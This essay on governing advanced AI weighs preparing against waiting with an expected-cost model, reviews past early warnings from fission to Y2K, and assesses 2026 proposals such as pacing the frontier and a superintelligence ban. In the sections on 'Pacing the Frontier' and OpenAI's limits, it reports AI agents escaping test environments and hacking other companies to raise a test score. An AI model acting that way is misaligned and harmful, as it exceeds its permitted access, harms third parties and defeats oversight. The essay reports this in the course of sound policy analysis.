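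Parson put AI among the hard cases. It is a loose collection of methods with many uses, so its effects depend on what people do with it. A law aimed at "AI" could easily cover too much or too little. Since then, the most advanced work has concentrated in a few companies, which gives regulators an obvious place to start. But unlike a nuclear reactor, a trained model is a file, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it elsewhere.

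He concluded that governments may have to act on risks like these before they know exactly what to control, and should be able to tighten, loosen or redirect the rules as they learn. This gives Brand's phrase "begin to build in" a more practical meaning, because an early corrective need not be right the first time if people can easily change it.

### When waiting is cheaper

The choice between acting and waiting depends on lead time, the time it takes to get safeguards working. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a dangerous form of AI will arrive within twenty years and do $1,000 billion of harm. Safeguards cost $10 billion, take five years to build, and halve the harm if they are ready in time. Assume also that the danger will not come in the first five years, so safeguards begun today would be ready.

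Never preparing has an expected cost of 10 per cent of $1,000 billion, or $100 billion. Preparing now costs $10 billion for certain and leaves a 10 per cent chance of $500 billion of harm, for an expected cost of $60 billion.

The third choice is to build the safeguards only after a clear warning. If the warning is certain to come at least five years ahead, this costs 10 per cent of $510 billion, or $51 billion. It is the cheapest policy, because nobody pays for safeguards against a danger that never arrives. But if the warning comes too late, waiting is no better than never preparing.

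| Policy | Expected cost if the chance of danger is 10% | Expected cost if the chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Never prepare | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Prepare now | $60 billion | $15 billion |
| Wait, with five years' warning certain | $51 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Wait, with an even chance of five years' warning | $75.5 billion | $7.6 billion |

In general, waiting is cheaper when

C(1 − pq) > p(1 − q)eL

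Here C is the cost of preparing, p is the chance of the danger, q is the chance of a warning long enough to act on, e is the share of the harm that safeguards prevent, and L is the harm without them. The left side is what waiting saves on safeguards, and the right side is the extra harm from warnings that come too late. With a 10 per cent chance of danger, waiting is better only if the chance of a timely warning is above about 82 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance of danger, waiting is better whatever the chance of a timely warning, because the safeguards cost more than the harm they would prevent on average.

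Surveys of AI researchers give governments little reason to count on a long warning, because the median forecast date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

Collingridge's first problem, early ignorance, is a reason to wait. If safeguards designed today were so badly aimed that they prevented only a tenth of the harm instead of half, preparing now would cost $100 billion, the same as doing nothing. It would then be better to wait and hope for a timely warning. Preparing may also mean giving up good things, such as the medical treatments in Kurzweil's reply to Joy. If safeguards prevented half the harm but delayed benefits worth $50 billion, preparing now would cost $110 billion.

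A cheaper first step can be better than either preparing in full or waiting. Suppose $2 billion spent now on training inspectors and drafting laws would cut the lead time for the full safeguards from five years to two, and so raise the chance of a sufficient warning from 50 to 90 per cent. The total expected cost would then fall to $57.9 billion, slightly less than preparing in full and much less than waiting. If the chance of danger is only 1 per cent, the first step makes almost no difference. This is probably the most defensible reading of Brand's proposal, since preparation can begin before anyone knows the final form of the safeguards.

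The example no longer works if the harm is human extinction. With a high enough L, the formula can justify almost any expense against any danger someone can imagine. People therefore need separate evidence for the probability, and they need to compare the danger with others that might be just as bad.

### Whether it was too early to prepare

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, made the strongest case for waiting in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He accepted that superhuman AI was compatible with the laws of physics, but thought researchers would first have to answer many easier questions that they could not yet answer. If forced to guess, he said, he would expect human-level AI to take "many more centuries or millennia". He did not object to a few people devoting their lives to the subject, but thought there was little worth saying about it yet and that others were already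 saying it well.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible when they were a century away, and still looked that way when they were five years away. If AI is like this, a timely warning is unlikely and waiting is risky.

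Aaronson has openly changed his mind about the date. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), he says he knows of no principle that would have let him predict what happened. He thinks he was wrong to put the burden of proof only on people who expected dramatic change, and so to treat not knowing as a reason to assume that things would stay much the same. In September 2025, he described how GPT-5 had helped him with a proof in his own field (quoted in Willison, 2025). In 2026, after a model had solved a famous geometry problem from 1946, he wrote *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*.

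Aaronson still holds the other half of his argument, that in 2008 there was nothing useful to do. When he joined OpenAI to work on safety, he explained in *OpenAI!* (Aaronson, 2022) that he had expected any earlier action to be "useless or counterproductive". He changed his mind because researchers such as his former student Paul Christiano had laid the foundations of a mathematical theory, and because there were now powerful systems on which to test ideas. In 2025 a reader of his blog argued that nobody had achieved anything significant with a ten-year head start on making AI safe, because most useful work requires an actual AI. Aaronson replied in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he still stood by asking Yudkowsky's circle in 2008 what exactly they wanted him to do.

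I think Aaronson is right that a warning is of little use without a task attached, and this applies directly to Brand. But Aaronson's own experience also gives some support to starting early. Christiano developed his theory before the systems that persuaded Aaronson existed, and it was one of the two things that made Aaronson's contribution possible. Early preparation may mostly consist of finding out which questions someone could usefully work on later.

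One scientist told Bess that worrying about the singularity was like telling a caveman at his campfire to beware of global warming. The comparison assumes that the singularity is as remote as global warming was for the caveman, who had thousands of years to spare. People in 2008 had no good way of knowing how long they had.

### Whether it distracts from present harms

Another objection is that talk of future machines draws attention away from harm that AI does now. Paul Topping, another reader of Aaronson's blog, argued that such warnings sound like science fiction and make people take the whole subject less seriously. He suspected that some AI enthusiasts encourage the warnings in order to hide their own bad behaviour. Aaronson answered that reasonable people in 2015 would have preferred to discuss biased recommendations on Facebook rather than chatbots that write students' essays, yet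 such chatbots were later built.

His answer shows that what seems a distraction today can become a problem later, but not that present and future problems never compete for attention. A legislature has limited time, and a researcher who studies superintelligence is not studying discrimination in hiring. Kurzweil made a similar complaint about Joy in Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), warning that pursuing broad relinquishment would distract people from developing the legal standards and defences they needed.

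Work on present harms and work on future ones conflict least when the same work helps with both. Aaronson sees the two kinds of harm as ends of one continuum, and hopes that learning to make today's systems do what people want will help with later ones. A method for explaining why a model rejected a loan application might also help reveal whether a stronger model was deceiving its developers. A treaty on superintelligence, however, would not help the person refused the loan. People who are unsure when the danger will come therefore have good reason to start with measures that are useful either way.

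### Whether the warning starts a race

The most troubling objection is that a warning can bring the danger closer, because telling people that a machine could overpower humanity also tells them that it would be extremely powerful. Aaronson says one can make a case that Yudkowsky's warnings had this effect. They drew the attention of Elon Musk and the founders of Google to the possibility of human-level AI, and Aaronson thinks this attention played a direct part in the founding of DeepMind and then OpenAI.

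Brand's own chapter contains the premises for this objection. If the mere prospect of a singularity makes haste a virtue, then telling more people about it should make more of them hurry. Brand describes this haste and proposes early warning as the remedy within a few paragraphs, but he does not notice that the diagnosis might undermine the remedy.

It is impossible to measure how much the warnings accelerated AI. Cheaper computing and the success of deep learning would have attracted companies anyway, though perhaps a few years later or with different leaders. In the example above, preparing now would still be better than silence and inaction unless the warning raised the chance of danger from 10 per cent to more than 18 per cent. A warning can therefore raise the danger somewhat and still be worthwhile, but only if people build the safeguards. If they build none, a warning that raises the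 chance even slightly only does harm.

The objection is therefore strongest against warnings like Brand's, which describe a danger without saying what anyone should build. Joy saw the problem more clearly. He feared an arms race above all, because "once such a race begins, it's very hard to end it", and he wanted limits that would bind everyone, enforced by inspectors. His limits may have been impractical, but they gave a company or government that took the warning seriously an alternative to trying to build the technology first.

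## Past early warnings and the safeguards proposed for AI

Brand gave no example of an early warning that had worked. Four well-known cases, from nuclear physics, genetics, atmospheric chemistry and computing, show how long people took to act on a warning and whether their safeguards helped.

### Szilard and the secrecy of fission

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms can split. In a chain reaction, each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. Szilard patented the idea and in 1936 assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After the Berlin discovery, he feared that Germany would build a bomb. In February 1939 he asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and several physicists in the United States not to publish measurements of the neutrons that splitting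 uranium atoms release.

The Americans held back their papers, some of them reluctantly, but the plan failed because Joliot-Curie refused, partly because related results were already out. In April his team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, more than enough for a chain reaction. Within days, physicists in Germany were writing to their government about uranium.

A second attempt in 1940, about sixteen months after Szilard's request, went better. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which could delay them until after the war. Szilard also persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested less pure graphite and found it unsuitable, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce.

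Historians still disagree about how much the secrecy achieved. Some German scientists suspected that impurities had spoiled Bothe's result, and the German army had other reasons to doubt that a bomb would be ready in time. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Szilard had changed course by then. In August 1939 he had helped to write the letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt about the bomb. The letter helped to start the American programme, so there is a precedent for Aaronson's fear that warnings about AI helped to start a race.

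### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, objected that the bacterium might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment. Within three years, new methods had made it easy to join DNA from different species. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

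About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with rules. They required more containment for experiments that seemed riskier, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. In June 1976, 23 months after the letter, the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants.

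Nobody is known to have fallen ill from recombinant DNA research, which could mean that containment worked or that there was little to contain. The institutes began to relax the rules within a few years, and insulin from engineered bacteria won American approval in 1982, so the caution caused little delay. James Watson, who signed the letter, later called it a mistake. Other critics complain that the organisers left biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda and let scientists write their own rules.

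The case supports Collingridge's advice to prefer measures that are easy to correct. The biologists did not know how large the danger was, so they started with strict rules and loosened them as evidence came in. The rules were also unusually easy to enforce, because most of the researchers they covered worked at universities and depended on the same few funders.

### Ozone, from 1974 to the Montreal Protocol

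In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The gases are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which react with ozone (O₃) in two steps:

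Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, four years after the warning. Manufacturers resisted wider limits, and governments did not act together until September 1987, when they signed the Montreal Protocol. At first they agreed only to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. But the treaty let them tighten the limits as the science improved, and by 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would end production by 1996. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them a reason to join.

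Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty. In their 2022 assessment, the treaty's scientific advisers expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The treaty had failures. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2018 atmospheric measurements revealed that somebody was making a banned CFC again. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

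People disagree about what finally made governments act. In 1985 British scientists reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, which made the danger visible. The next year DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits, when it could expect to sell substitutes. If either event was decisive, the 1974 warning was not enough alone, but it had prompted the research that let people understand the ozone hole within a couple of years of its discovery.

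### The year-2000 fault

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory. In 1999, a program working out the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 99 and get 34, but in 2000 it would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, but most organisations ignored it until the mid-1990s. They then rewrote dates with four digits or added rules for guessing the century, and tested the results. The consulting firm Gartner estimated that the work would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide.

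Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the danger had been a hoax. In the worst known failure, which came to light later, a hospital computer in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Critics of the year 2000 computer repairs could fairly point out that countries such as Italy and South Korea, and many small American firms, had done much less and suffered little more. Quiggin, the economist who reviewed Kurzweil's book, argued in 2005 that most organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke. The reply is that late starters relied on fewer computers, or bought software that suppliers had already repaired for customers who started early. Both arguments have some merit. The repairs to banks and telephone networks were probably worth the money, but much of the rest probably was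 not.

| Case | Warning | Action | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | February 1939 | American journals hold back papers, mid-1940 | About 16 months |
| Recombinant DNA | July 1974 | Rules for federal grants, June 1976 | 23 months |
| Ozone | June 1974 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years |
| Year-2000 fault | 1971 | Widespread repairs, from about 1996 | About 25 years |

What people stood to gain or lose by refusing to cooperate explains the results better than how fast they acted. A bank that ignored the year-2000 fault mainly hurt itself, and a country outside the Montreal Protocol lost trade. Joliot-Curie lost nothing by publishing and won credit for the discovery. The physicists acted fastest but achieved the least, while the programmers started very late and finished on time because they knew the exact deadline.

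### How many warnings are false alarms

In the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tested a common objection to precautions, that most alarms turn out to be false. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms and found four in which governments had regulated something that later proved harmless: the American swine flu scare of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a fungal disease of maize. Most of the others were real risks, unsettled questions, or alarms that had never led to any regulation.

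The result shows that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable. But Hansen and Tickner started from disputed cases rather than a complete list of warnings, so four in 88 is not the share of all warnings that are false. Their definition also leaves out false warnings that governments ignored, which may be the most common kind.

The four longer histories have a similar problem, because people chose these cases after they knew the outcome. Suppose experts issue 1,000 warnings, of which 20 are correct, and historians write about those 20 and the five silliest of the others. Someone who reads all 25 histories will conclude that 80 per cent of warnings are correct, when the true share is 2 per cent. The histories therefore can't show how likely the next warning is to be correct. They also can't show what would have happened without the safeguards, and a safeguard that works perfectly leaves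 the same evidence as one that nobody needed. They are more useful for showing how a particular safeguard succeeded or broke down.

### How AI differs from the four cases

Scientists could measure ozone, and everyone agreed that losing it was bad, but nobody has a comparable measure for AI. An AI system that finds a flaw in a bank's software may be useful or dangerous depending on who is using it. People also disagree about which abilities would make a system too risky to build.

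Many companies are developing advanced AI in countries that distrust each other. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If one company stops, the others can soon do whatever it declined to do, which makes this situation closer to Szilard's than to Berg's.

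Commercial pressure is also much stronger than it was among the biologists of 1974, few of whom expected to get rich soon. Anthropic called for a slowdown in June 2026, days after it reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion, as Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out. A company about to sell shares would not obviously want investors to think it might stop developing its product, so the timing doesn't prove bad faith. But the company answers to owners who will lose money if it waits and its rivals do not.

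AI has one advantage over the other cases, which is that many of the warnings come from the people building it. DuPont, which made CFCs, spent a decade resisting limits on them.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, apparently to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

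A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on the technical methods and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Amodei's, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported that the total had passed 1,200 by the next day.

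The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The letter is closer to the easy first step in the last section's example than any of the later proposals are. It has no legal force and binds none of the signatories.

One objection is that tools will not remove the reason companies race. Axios compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Every laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down, but any that slowed down alone would lose customers and staff. This is a good reason to want the tools, because a company that can check whether its rivals have slowed down has less to fear from doing the same. But somebody would still have to punish companies that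 did not slow down.

### Amodei's plan

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

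He followed this with an outline for legislation on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks it is possible to build it safely. He wants Congress to require five things:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
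2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help develop later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

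The waiting period responds directly to the feedback loop that Good described. AI already speeds up AI research, and Amodei worries that a new model would start building its successor before anyone had studied it. He would not ban all use of AI in research, since companies have long used it for routine jobs such as filtering data. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also says that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

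In December 2026 the plan was an essay and not yet a bill, so only the parts Anthropic had imposed on itself were in force. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research on making later models more capable. Anthropic calls this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

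Amodei expects other companies to copy such practices because they compete for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz thinks this works but suspects some candidates cite a practice because they want the job. His larger complaint is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and so encourages its rivals to go faster too.

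### What a six-week delay achieves

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said he wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend), and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Amodei would extend the delay if necessary.

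The AI Futures Project, which models how AI development might go, estimated that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about one day for every two or three weeks of delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its research. Its staff and existing models can keep looking for better methods to use in the next model. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

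The 14-day wait would have more effect than a single delay because it applies again to every new model and slows the feedback loop itself. Lifland estimates that if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about 4 weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone them by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively. These figures are medians of very wide distributions, and they assume that companies start in January 2027 and apply the wait to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

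The estimate of 2 to 3 days also covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Amodei's stated purpose was to make the next model safer and harder to steal. The six weeks are worthwhile if they achieve that, even if they slow nothing, but outsiders can't yet tell whether they will. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter more than the delay.

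Some critics consider the whole approach much too timid. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but changed this to 85 after seeing the figure of 14 days. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would then total twelve weeks.

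Lifland disagrees with Amodei. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is far too short for this, so international agreement is necessary. He would pause AI research and development now, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. Which of them is right depends mostly on how long it will take to learn to make superintelligence safe, and neither has strong evidence about that.

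### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before it passed each threshold. As Reece (2026) notes in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei is mainly concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are mainly concerned with how much smarter than people it gets.

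In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment. The people proposing the limits say the pause came "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

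Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is convenient but a poor basis for a limit, because a limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came from work after pretraining. They add that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to what matters but harder to express as a number.

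Altman went further in a podcast released on 6 December, saying he was not very confident that nothing would go wrong for people if companies allowed full recursive self-improvement. He said companies would therefore need to limit its speed and extent (Tom Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Newsweek, 2026). He considers these limits more important than requiring developers to let the public use each model before they use it for automated research. He does not expect the limits to last forever, because he thinks people will get smarter too, a hope he shares with Kurzweil.

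*Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity". In July he had agreed that it had already begun. He called himself a natural accelerationist who had reached his conclusion with regret. This gives his concern some credibility, but the limits would apply to his own company, among others, and he has not yet proposed one that anybody could enforce against it.

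### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stricter bill on 3 September and published it on 23 September. They cited a series of recent hackings by "rogue" models, according to a report in The Hill quoted in Slashdot's *Bernie Sanders Proposes Artificial Superintelligence Ban Amid Rogue AI Hackings* (2026). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a product. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

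The definitions are the bill's weakest part. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. That describes human-level AI, a much lower standard than superintelligence as most writers define it. The ban also covers "precursor" characteristics, which, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the ability to deceive people, to modify one's own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has such traits. Parson foresaw this difficulty when he warned that a law aimed at AI could easily cover too much.

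Some people who want strong regulation also oppose the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. But he considers a permanent ban by one country excessive. Casar acknowledged that others reject any mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

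The bill had not become law by December and had poor prospects in a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Several employees of AI companies support it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. In November, according to Reason, Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be easier to define, though legislators would still have to decide how much help from AI counts as self-improvement.

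The Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Two months later, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws or real enforcement.

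### Talks between the United States and China

Agreement with China, the most important safeguard by Lifland's argument, is also the least developed. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed the hotline but wants to keep American limits on AI chip exports to China. The same week, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

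Others want governments to go further. Roll Call reported that Senator Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate restrictions with Xi and seek a joint ban on superintelligence. In November, Hassabis endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, according to VandeHei and Allen.

A hotline does not limit what either country builds. The main objection to agreeing on limits is that one side might cheat. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, has called for an agreement with China on basic inspections. Compliance is harder to verify than it was for CFCs, which scientists could detect in the air thousands of kilometres from the factory. Still, the Montreal Protocol also began with modest promises, and a hotline could give both governments some of the information they would need to make stronger ones.

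| Measure | What sets it off | Who enforces it | Legal status, December 2026 | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July open letter | Nothing yet; it asks for tools to use later | Nobody | Request to the US government | Companies would still have reasons to race |
| Amodei's plan | A new frontier model, with a wait if it is much more capable | A federal agency, with outside evaluators | Outline for a law | Regulatory capture, or too little delay |
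| Anthropic's training delay | The company's own judgement of its security and alignment | Anthropic | Voluntary | Postpones danger by only days |
| OpenAI's limits | A model reaches a capability threshold | Not stated | Proposal | No first limit and no penalty |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Human-level ability or precursor traits | A new federal department | Bill, not law | Covers AI already in use |
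| US–China talks | An AI incident, for the hotline | The two governments | No published binding limit | Neither side can check the other |

### Regulatory capture and antitrust

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which established companies use regulation to keep out competitors. His reason, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, was that risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If compliance cost $10 million a year, for example, it would take a thousandth of a $10 billion company's revenue but half of a $20 million start-up's. Sacks added that such rules would not work at all for the many small, specialised models that businesses now use.

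How far the objection applies depends on which models Congress regulates. Amodei's proposals, as worded, concern frontier models, and a start-up that adapts a small model for accountants would not be training one. But safety advocates also worry about smaller models, because people can download them and remove their safeguards. If Congress extended the rules to those models, Sacks would have a much better case. It is reasonable to suspect that large companies gain from regulation, but that is a reason to examine each rule. A rule can increase Anthropic's profits and still prevent a disaster, much as the limits on CFCs may have helped DuPont.

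Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and an agreement between companies to slow AI development could look like a violation. The Patriot Post's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) attacked the idea of suspending the law "so you can form a cartel".

A law imposing the same waiting period on every company would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than a deal with each other. It would also keep a cautious company from losing ground to its rivals. But Sacks objects to compulsory rules, so companies that backed such a law to avoid being accused of forming a cartel would risk being accused of regulatory capture.
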